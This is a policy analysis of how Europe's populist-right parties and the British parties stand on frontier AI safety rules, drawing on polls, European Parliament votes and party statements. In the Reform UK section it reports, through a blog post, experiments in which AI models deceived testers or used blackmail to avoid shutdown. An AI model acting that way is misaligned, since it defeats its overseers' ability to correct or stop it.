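# Whether Europe's populist right could turn AI safety into a partisan issue

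## The parties, the policies and the two paths

AI safety policy is the rules and institutions meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems. It includes testing a model before release, reporting serious incidents to an authority, and giving that authority the power to stop a dangerous model. European governments created most of the current rules and institutions between 2023 and 2026, and they have played little part in elections.

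Over roughly the same years, nationalist parties that set "the people" against an elite and campaign mainly on immigration and sovereignty have risen to or near the top of the polls in several of Europe's largest countries. Most of these populist-right parties have no settled view on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They could come to oppose safety rules as red tape, turn against the companies that build the models, or continue to leave the subject alone.

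### Four parties

| Party | Record in national government | European Parliament group | Next national election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform UK (Britain) | None | None, since Britain left the EU in 2020 | By August 2029 |
| Rassemblement National, RN (France) | None | Patriots for Europe | Presidential, April–May 2027 |
| Alternative für Deutschland, AfD (Germany) | None | Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | 2029 |
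| Fratelli d'Italia, FdI (Italy) | Head of the coalition formed in October 2022 | European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | By the end of 2027 |

Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, led British polls for most of 2025 but has since lost that lead, although plenty of writing about the party still assumes it is ahead. *Reform fall in polls as Labour now lead with all pollsters* (Herbert, 2026) reported that Labour was ahead with every pollster by 22 September 2026. At the end of November, YouGov's *Voting intention, 29-30 November 2026* (2026) put Labour on 25%, with Reform and the Conservatives level on 22%. Another pollster, More in Common, had Reform third on 19% that month, its first score below 20% in that series since October 2024. The source for that figure, *Reform sinks to 19%, falling below 20% for first time* (2026), is from Reform Watch, a site hostile to the party, but the same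 page quotes Danny Kruger, a Reform MP, conceding a loss of support to Labour after "a very difficult year". Reform seems to be in second or third place with about a fifth of the vote, and the next election may be more than two years away.

RN is much closer to power. France's presidential election takes place in two rounds, on 18 April and 2 May 2027. Sondagio's *Sondage présidentielle 2027* (2026), which averages polls from seven pollsters, put Marine Le Pen at 33.9% of first-round voting intentions in mid-November, 15 points ahead of the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon. Her support in individual polls ranged from 31% to 40%. The average assumes that the centre unites behind one candidate. Leading the first round would not guarantee Le Pen the presidency, and she lost the run-off in both 2017 and 2022.

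Who speaks for RN is also less clear than it was. Until the summer, a court ban on holding office kept Le Pen from running, and Jordan Bardella, the party's president, looked like the probable presidential candidate. On 7 July 2026 an appeal court upheld her conviction for embezzling public funds but shortened the ban, and she announced her candidacy that evening. Xinhua's *French RN leader Le Pen announces 2027 presidential bid after appeal ruling* (2026) also reports that she would make Bardella prime minister and planned a further appeal. Remarks on AI from both Le Pen and Bardella therefore matter, and the two may disagree.

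The AfD leads the polls in Germany by a margin that depends on the pollster. Infratest's survey for the broadcaster ARD had it on 27% and Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats on 20%, as fuldainfo's *Infratest* (2026) reported on 3 December. The gap was five points in Forsa's weekly poll and ten in the November survey by YouGov (2026). The party remains out of office because the other parties refuse to cooperate with it, a policy Germans call the firewall.

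The firewall is about to face its hardest test so far. In September the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, according to news.de's *Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*, and finished three seats short of a majority. The state parliament is due to vote on 8 December on whether Ulrich Siegmund becomes the AfD's first state premier, according to Reuters' *Germany's AfD in push to appoint 1st-ever state premier in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The premier would have almost no say over frontier models. The office does bring some influence in the Bundesrat, the federal chamber where the states vote on national law, but Saxony-Anhalt has only four of its 69 votes.

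Fratelli d'Italia is the only one of the four to have led a national government. It won 26% in September 2022, Giorgia Meloni became prime minister the following month, and polls through 2025 generally put the party a few points higher. Its coalition partners sit in different groups in the European Parliament. The Lega sits with RN in Patriots for Europe, and Forza Italia sits with the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group.

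These parties are not a bloc. In May 2024 the European Parliament group to which RN and the AfD both belonged expelled the AfD, after its lead candidate told an Italian newspaper that not every member of the SS was automatically a criminal. The AfD then founded ESN. The parties still have weight when they vote alike. When the current term began in July 2024, Patriots had 84 of the 720 seats, ECR had 78 and ESN had 25. Together with the EPP's 188, that makes 375, which is 14 more than a majority. The centre-right EPP can therefore in principle pass or gut a law with their votes, without the liberals or the left.

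The label is disputed. Reuters calls the AfD "far-right", and Xinhua uses the same term for Le Pen. The political scientist Cas Mudde usually writes "populist radical right", meaning parties that combine populism with nativism and a taste for strict order. The parties mostly prefer "patriotic" or "conservative", and some have taken or threatened legal action over the label. In March 2024 the BBC apologised to Reform for calling it far-right. That same month France's highest administrative court rejected RN's complaint against the interior ministry, which had classed the party as "extreme right" in election statistics. In Saxony-Anhalt the security authorities class the AfD as extremist. "Populist right" is looser than any of these terms and does not imply that Reform and the AfD are equally radical. It refers to the trait that matters for AI, a habit of describing politics as a people cheated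 by an elite. It is an open question whether the parties will cast the regulators in Brussels or the companies in California as that elite.

### What the safety rules are

The core of the EU's AI safety policy is one chapter of the 2024 AI Act. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. Every maker of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

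Heavier duties fall on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model, a threshold that only large and expensive training runs cross. The developer must then:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the severe risks it could pose across the Union;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm;
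- protect the model against theft and tampering.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

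Britain has no comparable law, but it has an institute that tests frontier models, often before release, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Developers give it access voluntarily. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and it cannot block a release.

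A populist-right government could undo Britain's AI Security Institute more easily than the EU's AI Act. A French president hostile to the Act could not unilaterally end the Commission's powers. Amending the law takes a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments, so Le Pen would need support from other governments. The AI Security Institute is part of a British government department and no Act of Parliament protects it, so ministers could shrink or close it without a vote in Parliament. They would need a vote to give it legal powers. Reform is further from office than RN, however.

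### Four questions that get mixed up with this one

Politicians talk about AI often and about frontier risks rarely, so most of what a party has on record concerns something else.

General AI regulation is the policy area closest to AI safety, but most of the AI Act has nothing to do with frontier models. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The digital omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package to simplify and delay parts of EU digital law, was largely about allowing more time before those high-risk duties apply. A party that welcomes the delay has taken a position on recruitment software and compliance costs, but it may have no opinion on whether a developer should test a model for bioweapons knowledge.

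Populist-right parties also have strong views on the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, which govern how platforms handle illegal or harmful content. They usually frame the issue as censorship. These views are the easiest to mistake for positions on AI, because several large technology companies both run a social network and build frontier models. A call to "stand up to Big Tech" can therefore be a demand that social networks stop deleting the party's posts.

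Data centres raise questions about land, electricity, water and local consent. A party can seek the investment nationally while its councillors oppose construction in their own districts, and neither position concerns what the models inside can do. A party that wants to tax automation, or hopes that robots will make immigrant labour unnecessary, is taking a position on the labour market rather than on AI safety.

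The four questions still matter, because they are probably how most parties will come to take up AI safety, if they do at all. Voters can see a data centre or a lost job, but not a model evaluation. But a party's position on one of these questions is weak evidence of its position on safety.

### Two paths, or neither

On the deregulatory path, a party campaigns against AI safety rules as red tape, censorship or foreign control. To give an invented example, a politician might say, "Brussels wants a permit for every clever idea a German engineer has, and we will tear the permits up." A party qualifies only if it targets the safety rules themselves, so general enthusiasm for AI is not enough.

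On the tech-sceptic path, a party treats AI companies as an elite that threatens jobs, families or the nation, and it campaigns for limits on them. One of its politicians might say, "A handful of billionaires in California are building machines to replace your son, and nobody in this country ever got a vote on it." A party can take this path without supporting AI safety policy. The limits it asks for might be age checks on chatbots or protection for truck drivers, and might leave the testing of frontier models unchanged. People who want stronger safety rules could find a tech-sceptic party a useful ally, or one that campaigns loudly but does little for their cause.

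The last possibility is that the party has no fixed position. It ignores the subject, or its leading figures contradict one another. Any press office could write this invented example: "Artificial intelligence is a great opportunity and a great danger, and our country must be ready for both." A party may stay in this position without moving to either of the two paths. Parties go for decades without a real position on many technical subjects, until an opponent, a donor or an event forces them to choose.

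An issue is partisan when knowing someone's party helps you predict their position. Mandatory testing of frontier models would be partisan if, for example, 85% of Green voters and 30% of AfD voters supported it. If 70% of every party's voters supported it, the public would still be divided, but knowing someone's party would not help you predict their position. Partisan divisions normally appear among politicians before they appear among voters, who have little reason to hold a firm view on model evaluations until someone they trust gives them one.

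One party therefore cannot make an issue partisan alone. If the AfD attacked safety testing and the Christian Democrats agreed, the two parties would no longer differ on it, and the divide would be between right and left. Either path could also make AI safety partisan. A populist right that demanded hard limits on AI companies, while the centre defended them as national champions, would split the parties as surely as one that campaigned against red tape. In the United States, AI divides the Republican coalition as well as the two parties, which is one reason to doubt that Europe will simply copy a partisan divide from there.

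A party can oppose the AI Act without opposing AI safety, and confusing the two is the most common mistake in this area. It may object to the high-risk rules but not to the chapter on frontier models. It may accept the duties but want Paris or Rome, rather than the Commission, to decide which models are too dangerous. Or it may think the Act is too weak where it matters and too burdensome for small firms. Support for the Act does not always reflect concern about AI safety either, since some supporters wanted its limits on facial recognition and gave little thought to frontier models.

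A populist-right party's vote against an EU digital law is also weak evidence that it opposes AI safety rules, because these parties resist new EU powers over almost anything. As a hypothetical example, if a party hostile to AI safety rules would vote against such a law 95% of the time, and a party that dislikes Brussels but has no view on AI would do so 80% of the time, an observer who initially thinks the two equally likely should respond to a vote against by raising the probability of hostility from 50% to about 54%. Even this weak evidence is unavailable for Reform UK, which has no seats in Brussels and so does not vote on EU laws.

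## How to establish a party's position, and what European Parliament votes show

The position grid uses five questions that are narrower than whether a party likes the AI Act, because the answer to that would not show where the party stands on AI safety. For each question, the grid records the direction of the party's position and the strength of the evidence for it.

| Question | A position for limits | A position against limits |
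|---|---|---|
| Rules for frontier models | A public body must test a model before release | Abolish the power to withdraw a model |
| General AI regulation | Keep the duties on recruitment and credit software | Repeal or delay those duties |
| Big Tech and speech law | Fine platforms that leave illegal content up | Repeal the Digital Services Act |
| Data centres | Let councils refuse them | Override local objections |
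| AI and work | Tax automation, or reserve some jobs for people | Leave the matter to employers |

The direction is "for limits", "against", "mixed" or "silent". The evidence gets a score:

- 0: there is none;
- 1: one politician has made a remark;
- 2: an official party text, such as a manifesto or a formal amendment, takes a position;
- 3: the party has done something costly, such as voting, passing a law or taking a decision in office.

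The scale runs from what is easiest for a party to do to what is hardest. A party can disown a remark the same day, but it has to argue internally about a manifesto, and a vote or a decision in office can make enemies.

Each score applies only to the question the act settled. A vote to delay the rules on recruitment software gets a 3 on general AI regulation and no score on frontier models. If two pieces of evidence conflict, the entry follows the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, the entry is "mixed", with the dates noted. Suppose a party's manifesto calls for a national testing centre for frontier models, but its digital spokesman calls testing a racket. The entry would be "for limits, 2", and the spokesman's remark would be a reason to check the party's position again after its next congress.

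A party can score high on a subject without caring about it. Members of the European Parliament often vote dozens of times in a sitting, and most follow a list that their group's staff prepare. The leader of a party that scores a 3 may never have thought about the subject, and the party might easily reverse its position.

### Four ways to misread the evidence

Hostility to speech law is easily mistaken for hostility to AI safety, so attacks on the Digital Services Act count only under Big Tech and speech law in the grid.

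Another error is to read opposition to Brussels as opposition to the rule itself. In June 2026 the ECR Group complained that the digital omnibus gave businesses too little relief from regulatory duties and moved powers from national governments to the Commission. In the same statement Assita Kanko, one of the group's negotiators, praised the omnibus for banning "nudifier" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. It helps to ask whether a party would accept the same rule from its own national government, though often the party has never had to say.

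It is also easy to mistake one member's position for the party's. A handful of specialists handle technical laws in the European Parliament. Virginie Joron of Rassemblement National tabled *Enmienda 119* to the omnibus on behalf of the Patriots, and Stefano Cavedagna of Fratelli d'Italia co-signed *Amendement 122* for the ECR. Both are official group texts and score 2 for the group, but they are weaker evidence of what Le Pen or Meloni thinks, because colleagues with no interest in AI tend to leave the subject to the specialists.

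A party that has never mentioned the testing of frontier models scores 0, because it has neither accepted nor opposed it. Abstentions are harder to interpret. They are deliberate, but they show little about a member's position until someone gives a reason, and members sometimes abstain on the same text for opposite reasons.

### The AI Act, March 2024

The Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Most of the populist right voted in favour. At the time, RN, the AfD and Italy's Lega sat in the Identity and Democracy (ID) group, and Fratelli d'Italia sat in the ECR. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the ID vote as 41 for, 1 against and 11 abstentions, and the ECR vote as 38 for, 8 against and 13 abstentions.

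The national totals further narrow down how individual parties voted. Only one ID member voted against the Act, and only one French member of any party abstained, so at most two of the RN members who took part can have opposed it or abstained. No Italian voted against it, so nobody from Fratelli d'Italia or the Lega did, although seven Italians abstained. Of the 44 Polish members who voted, 43 were in favour, so Law and Justice, then the ECR's largest party, backed the Act almost unanimously. The AfD's whole delegation could be among Germany's 19 abstentions, but the totals do not prove that it abstained.

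RN therefore helped pass the law that contains Europe's rules for frontier models. The party voted for limits on AI in general, but this is poor evidence of its position on frontier models, because members voted on a single package that also covered issues such as police facial recognition and consumers' right to complain.

A roll call does not show members' reasons, so a vote against the Act does not establish that a party wanted less regulation of AI companies. The Left, the Parliament's most left-wing group, was the group most opposed to the Act, with 21 of its 29 voting members against. Yet two years later it condemned the EU for reopening the Act to give those companies relief.

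### The digital omnibus, March to June 2026

The Parliament held all its votes on the AI part of the omnibus in 2026. That part postpones the high-risk duties, lightens some requirements for smaller companies, removes an overlap with the rules for machinery and adds the nudifier ban. It leaves the main duties of frontier developers in place.

Almost all MEPs supported the revision of the Artificial Intelligence Act at first. The two responsible committees approved the text on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. On 26 March the full Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) shows that all 74 ECR members and all 83 Patriots who voted were in favour, including the whole Fratelli d'Italia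 delegation of 24 in the ECR and Bardella in the Patriots. ESN supplied 25 votes in favour, including those of all 15 AfD members, and its only abstentions came from two Poles.

That unity was more limited than it seems. On the same day, the ECR forced a separate vote on one of the committees' amendments, and the right split. Sixty-six ECR members and 76 Patriots voted against the amendment, with Fratelli d'Italia and RN among the parties opposed. It passed with the support of all 15 AfD members, seven of the eight Czech Patriots who took part, and most of the EPP, the Socialists and the liberals.

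The right-wing groups also proposed amendments that went further than the text. Before the vote, ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that the ECR had proposed exempting internal AI systems that companies use for essential business operations. Thirteen ECR amendments went to a roll call and all failed, the most successful by 220 votes to 406, according to the European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026). ESN's amendments also failed, but without a roll call, so there is no list of who supported them.

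The group's thinking is clearer from two Patriots amendments than from the final vote. One would have let smaller companies follow simplified versions of several high-risk duties, but only if they, or the maker of the underlying model, had trained it on computers inside the EU. The Parliament voted on the two parts separately. The simplification won 206 votes and the condition only 112, so a large part of the right must have withheld its support for the condition. The proposal combined deregulation with digital sovereignty, the aim of depending less on foreign technology companies, and neither of the two paths describes that combination well.

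The other amendment is the closest any of these votes came to frontier models. The omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, responsible for supervising certain AI systems built on general-purpose models. They include products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot sold by the model's developer. The Patriots tried to delete this change and lost by 195 to 443. The amendment concerned who should supervise these systems, so a party could have voted for it whether it wanted strict national supervision or none. The vote alone therefore doesn't show opposition to the oversight of powerful AI.

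By June the right had stopped supporting the package. Negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments had agreed a final text on 7 May, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 62 of 75 ECR voters and 51 of 77 Patriots voters abstained. All 22 ESN voters also abstained, including every AfD member who took part.

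Only seven French members of any party voted in favour and 57 abstained, so most of RN's delegation almost certainly abstained as well. In Fratelli d'Italia nobody voted against, since nobody in the ECR did, and at most ten of its 24 members can have voted in favour. The ECR supplied only 13 votes for the text, and three of those came from the Sweden Democrats. (No Swedish member abstained or stayed away.)

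This time the groups gave reasons. Piotr Müller, who handled the subject for the ECR, said his group would abstain because the text did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Patriots and ESN made the same complaint. The Patriots also tabled a motion to reject the deal. After it failed by 468 votes to 135, most of their members abstained on the deal itself. The liberal Renew Europe group also thought the simplification too timid, but most of its members voted for the deal.

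The French result shows why an abstention is hard to interpret without knowing the reason for it. Bardella's delegation abstained, but *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that President Macron's allies in Renew and the French members of the Socialists largely abstained too.

A smaller vote in May, on a non-binding resolution about AI and EU trade, divided the right differently. The resolution recommended measures such as AI advice for exporters and better customs checks. HowTheyVote.eu's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* records 68 ECR members in favour and 8 against, and 51 Patriots in favour, 7 against and 19 abstaining. In ESN, 23 of 26 voted against, which must include at least 11 of the AfD's 15 members.

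The table gives each result as votes for, votes against and abstentions. The last column counts the votes in favour, excluding those from the groups to the right of the EPP.

| Vote | Whole Parliament | ECR | RN's group | AfD's group | In favour without these groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, March 2024 | 523–46–49 | 38–8–13 | 41–1–11 (ID) | 41–1–11 (ID) | 444 |
| Omnibus, first position, March 2026 | 569–45–23 | 74–0–0 | 83–0–0 | 25–0–2 | 387 |
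| AI and trade, May 2026 | 527–62–59 | 68–8–0 | 51–7–19 | 1–23–2 | 407 |
| Omnibus, final text, June 2026 | 423–57–174 | 13–0–62 | 20–6–51 | 0–0–22 | 390 |

The Parliament has not held a comparable vote on AI liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes damage. In February 2025, before any plenary vote, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on the subject.

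### What the votes put in the grid

On general AI regulation, the AfD's entry is "against, 3". The party supported the relief in March and abstained in June, when its group was complaining that the relief was too small. RN's entry is "mixed, 3", because it voted for the Act in 2024 and spent 2026 trying to loosen it. Fratelli d'Italia's entry is also "mixed, 3", but it is less certain. The party did not oppose the Act, though some of its members may have abstained.

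These judgements rest on amendments and stated reasons as much as on votes. Supporting the omnibus in March shows little about a party's position, because about a hundred Socialists also voted for it. The right differed by trying to go further than the omnibus did.

All three parties score 0 on frontier models because no vote covered whether developers should test their models or whether the Commission should be able to stop a dangerous one. The votes also leave the entries for speech law, data centres and work empty. National motions and statements may fill some of these gaps, and every entry for Reform UK has to come from them because the party has no members in the European Parliament.

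### Did the centre-right need these parties?

The EPP can form a majority either with the groups to its right or with the Socialists and liberals. EU Matrix, which tracks the Parliament's votes, found that the EPP sided with the Socialists against the Patriots 56.6% of the time and with the Patriots against the Socialists 14.7% of the time. In most of the remaining votes, all three groups voted the same way.

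The EPP has used a right-wing majority when it wanted one. In November 2025 it needed votes from the groups to its right to cut back the rules that make companies report on pollution and labour abuses in their supply chains. All three groups voted with it, and the result was 382 to 249, according to Brussels Signal's *EPP joins new right-wing majority in European Parliament, say Patriots* (2025).

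AI has been different, as votes on migration and AI on 26 March 2026 show. The migration vote opened negotiations on a law to speed up the return of people staying illegally in the EU. It passed by 389 to 206, with 182 of the votes in favour coming from the ECR, the Patriots and ESN. Without them the result would have been 207 to 206, and if they had voted against the proposal, it would have failed. The same three groups supplied 182 votes for the AI omnibus, which would have passed by 387 to 45 without them.

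It is even clearer that the EPP, the Socialists and Renew could have passed the June deal without other groups' votes. They supplied 338 votes in favour, and the text needed only more votes for than against, because abstentions do not count towards the result. If every other member who took part had voted against, the deal would still have passed by 338 to 316. In 2024 the same three groups gave the AI Act 362 votes, which was also enough to pass it alone.

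The right's divisions are part of the explanation. *Countering the far right in the European Parliament* (Halikiopoulou and Vasilopoulou, 2026), written for a centre-left foundation, found that the three groups rarely vote together. The ECR is usually closest to the EPP and ESN furthest away. *The heterogeneity of the ‘far right’* (Varriale, 2026), published by the EPP's think tank, attributes part of the division to economics. Most ECR parties favour free markets and a small state, while several Patriots parties, including RN, want the state to steer the economy and protect national industry. That would explain why the amendment about European computers did poorly.

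### Is a right-wing majority weakening the AI rules?

Digital-rights groups can reasonably argue that the rules are getting weaker. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) argued that the package delays key protections and reduces transparency, and that the EU should have helped companies apply the Act instead of reopening it. For example, someone wrongly rejected by a recruitment system will have to wait longer for the Act's protection.

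Centrist parties did most of the weakening, however. Ursula von der Leyen of the EPP leads the Commission, which proposed the omnibus. The two members who steered it through the Parliament, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, came from the EPP and Renew respectively, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. The day before the Commission published its proposal, the centrist governments of France and Germany, led by Macron and Merz, jointly called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause that June, but he is a less clear example of centrist pressure because his centre-right government depended on the Sweden Democrats. The national governments adopted the final law on 29 June 2026.

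A better version of the claim is about bargaining. The EPP can threaten to make a deeper cut with the right if the Socialists refuse a moderate one. The threat was credible because the supply-chain vote came only days before the Commission proposed the omnibus. Socialist members may have accepted a delay they disliked to avoid something worse, and a roll call would not show that. Halikiopoulou and Vasilopoulou similarly argue that, in the Parliament generally, the larger right has given the EPP an alternative it used to lack.

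If the EPP was making that threat on AI, it did not carry it out. On 26 March it had a right-wing majority available, as the migration vote showed, and could have passed any of the ECR's thirteen amendments, but it let them all fail. *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, an ECR statement, accused the EPP and Renew of talking about deregulation and then voting against it. In it, Müller said the ECR had already helped to move parts of both groups on migration, and promised to keep up the pressure on economic policy. Three months later the EPP passed the final text with the centre, and most of the ECR abstained.

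## Reform UK

The evidence on Reform consists of pledges and remarks about online speech, personal data and energy, which barely touch on frontier models. According to The Next Web's *Reform UK wants to scrap the UK GDPR*, the party has published few technology policies beyond a general ambition to make Britain a leader in fields such as AI.

### Online speech

Reform's best-known technology policy is to repeal the Online Safety Act, which a Conservative government passed in October 2023 with Labour's support. Reform made the Act a campaign issue in late July 2025, a few days after the law began requiring age checks for pornography and other material harmful to children. At a press conference the party had billed as being about crime, Nigel Farage and his close aide Zia Yusuf talked at length about the Act and promised to repeal it immediately, as Walker (2025) reported in *Social media safety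 laws are 'borderline dystopian'*. Farage admitted he did not have "a perfect answer" for what should replace it, according to The Independent's *Reform pledges to scrap Online Safety Act over free speech concerns*.

Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, responded that Farage was on the side of people like the sex offender Jimmy Savile, and Farage demanded an apology. A law that both main parties had supported became a partisan issue within days.

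Repeal would have some effect on AI. In January 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, used the Act to investigate the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom would lose that power if a Reform government repealed the Act without replacing it. But Farage and Yusuf attacked the Act as censorship, so the position grid lists the pledge only under speech law.

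### Personal data

In 2026 Farage and Robert Jenrick, the party's economic spokesman, promised to abolish the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's data protection law that Britain kept after Brexit. They would replace it with a lighter law modelled on New Zealand's, under which the largest fine is NZ$50,000, or a little over £20,000. British regulators can currently fine a company millions of pounds. The pledge was part of a package for small businesses, but Jenrick said the GDPR had strangled "small businesses and tech firms alike".

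This is the closest Reform has come to a position on general AI regulation, although the party did not present it as one. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on recruitment and credit software, but its data protection law does have rules on automated decisions. If a lender's software turns someone down without human involvement, that person can contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. Labour loosened these rules in 2025 but kept the right to a human review. New Zealand's privacy law has no such right, so copying it faithfully would remove the right from British law. The Next Web reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for suspending drivers automatically, under the GDPR, which contains the equivalent EU rules.

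It is not clear how much of this Reform intends. The party has not published a draft law or named the regulator that would enforce it. It says personal data could still flow freely between Britain and the EU, but has not explained why the European Commission would agree that New Zealand's model gives equivalent protection. The Commission has recognised New Zealand's law as adequate since 2012, which helps Reform's case, but that decision did not cover a country moving away from the GDPR. Mel Stride, the Conservative shadow chancellor, complained about the lack of detail, and Labour called the package "unworkable and unserious". Reform has a direct interest in the subject, because the campaign group Good Law Project is suing the party under the UK GDPR for allegedly refusing to tell people what data it holds about them.

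Reform is much less wary of data when the state uses it for immigration enforcement. Its plan for mass deportations, which Farage and Yusuf presented in August 2025, relies on combining records from bodies such as the Home Office, the tax authority, the police and the health service so that officials can find people who are in the country illegally. Matching records on that scale requires software, which will make mistakes. A government that carried out both pledges would run a large automated system for identifying people while weakening the law that lets them challenge the results of such systems. Farage's objection to surveillance seems to depend on whom the state is looking for, since he has opposed Labour's plan for digital identity cards as an intrusion by the state.

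The party also treats AI as a useful tool in local government. In June 2025 it set up a unit to look for waste in the councils it runs and promised to use AI in the search. Yusuf later led the unit. All this makes Reform unlikely to oppose AI in general, though none of it is AI safety policy.

### Farage and the active state

Reform UK wants to scrap the GDPR and cut taxes on small firms, but Farage does not consistently favour a smaller role for the state, so the party might not leave AI companies alone. In April 2025 he called for the government to nationalise British Steel, and two months later he said in Port Talbot, Wales, that he wanted to reopen the town's blast furnaces. Reform's 2024 manifesto had already proposed taking half of each utility company into public ownership.

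Reform now combines the two economic outlooks that divide the populist right in the European Parliament. It could apply its thinking on steel to AI and demand a British-owned developer, with public money and protection from foreign takeover. Reform could support this form of digital sovereignty without taking a position on whether anyone should test the developer's models. This policy might discourage testing, since a government that owns part of a company has a reason to overlook its problems.

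Farage's clearest remark about AI was part of an argument about energy. Early in 2026 he argued that Britain needed more oil, gas and nuclear power, partly to supply AI and data centres, and said that Reform was "the only party really thinking about this". He mentioned cryptocurrency in the same passage for the same reason.

### Five politicians and one blogger

The table covers the five Reform politicians whose views would matter most.

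| Politician | Role | Closest statement to AI policy | On AI risk, AI safety rules or AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigel Farage | Leader | Britain needs more energy for AI and data centres | None known |
| Robert Jenrick | Economy spokesman | The GDPR holds back tech firms | None known |
| Zia Yusuf | Home affairs spokesman | The Online Safety Act suppresses free speech | None known |
| Danny Kruger | MP | None known | None known |
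| Richard Tice | Deputy leader | Not established | Not established |

A politician marked "None known" may still have mentioned the subject, since senior politicians give hundreds of interviews, and Jenrick and Kruger were Conservative MPs for years before they joined Reform. It is reasonable to conclude that none of the first four has made AI risk a theme, but even that conclusion would be too strong for Tice.

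A remark from one of them might not bind the party. In August 2026 Farage publicly rebuked Yusuf for his language (Mahmood, 2026, *Reform civil war*).

The fullest case for AI safety rules from Reform's side of politics comes from Gawain Towler, who was Farage's press officer for many years. In Towler's blog post *The Coming Storm*, written in early 2026, he describes experiments in which AI models deceived their testers or resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He expects mass unemployment among office workers and attacks on data centres. He wants a Reform government to "legislate ruthlessly on AI", and his proposals include:

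- kill switches and audited research into keeping AI under control;
- a ban on AI systems that improve themselves autonomously, unless Parliament oversees them;
- compulsory open-source release of any model above a certain level of capability;
- taxes on AI companies to pay for retraining, and tax breaks for firms that keep human staff;
- AI that is British-owned and British-controlled.

The third proposal would largely defeat the first, because once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can switch off all the copies. But the post is good evidence that someone can argue for strict limits on frontier models in Reform's own vocabulary. Towler blames the danger partly on Britain's target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, which he thinks has left the country short of electricity. He expects the "lanyard class" of managers and policy advisers to lose most,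 and tradesmen to lose least. He also wants Britain to stop depending on American and Chinese companies.

Towler's argument is close to the tech-sceptic path. The large difference is that he wants much more energy and a national AI industry, so he objects to foreign control and unsupervised machines rather than to AI itself. Farage could adopt most of the argument without contradicting anything he is known to have said. There is no sign that he has done so, and a blog post does not commit the party to a position.

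### The other parties

Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, has gone much further than Farage. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", because AI might soon improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or control. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reported that he wanted countries to agree on four "guardrails": humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and governments should keep AI from people who would misuse it. Burnham plans to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

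He also had the AI Security Institute publish a letter it had sent him. The institute's leaders wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. They said they were highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance.

Burnham's government has been less keen on passing a law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained in October of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a position between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). A week later, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 6 December,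 six days after Burnham's warning, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. He argued that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI, according to Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026).

Reynolds and Burnham can both be right. The leading developers are mostly American, and a British law would not stop them from training a model in Texas, but it could require tests before a company sells the model in Britain or give the AI Security Institute a legal right of access. In September, Burnham faced questions in the Commons about a newspaper report that Anthropic, one of the largest American developers, had withheld its latest model from the institute.

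The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, is closer to the deregulatory path. In July 2026 she said that Britain should not "overregulate to the point where the companies don't even come here", as Koopman (2026) reported in *Kemi Badenoch*. She compared AI with the internet of the early 1990s and added that "the cat's out of the bag" and "we can't control it". Her warning was general, since the speech was about growth, energy prices and capital markets, and she did not attack any particular safety rule. Still, a Reform leader who wanted to campaign against AI regulation would find that Badenoch had already taken a similar position.

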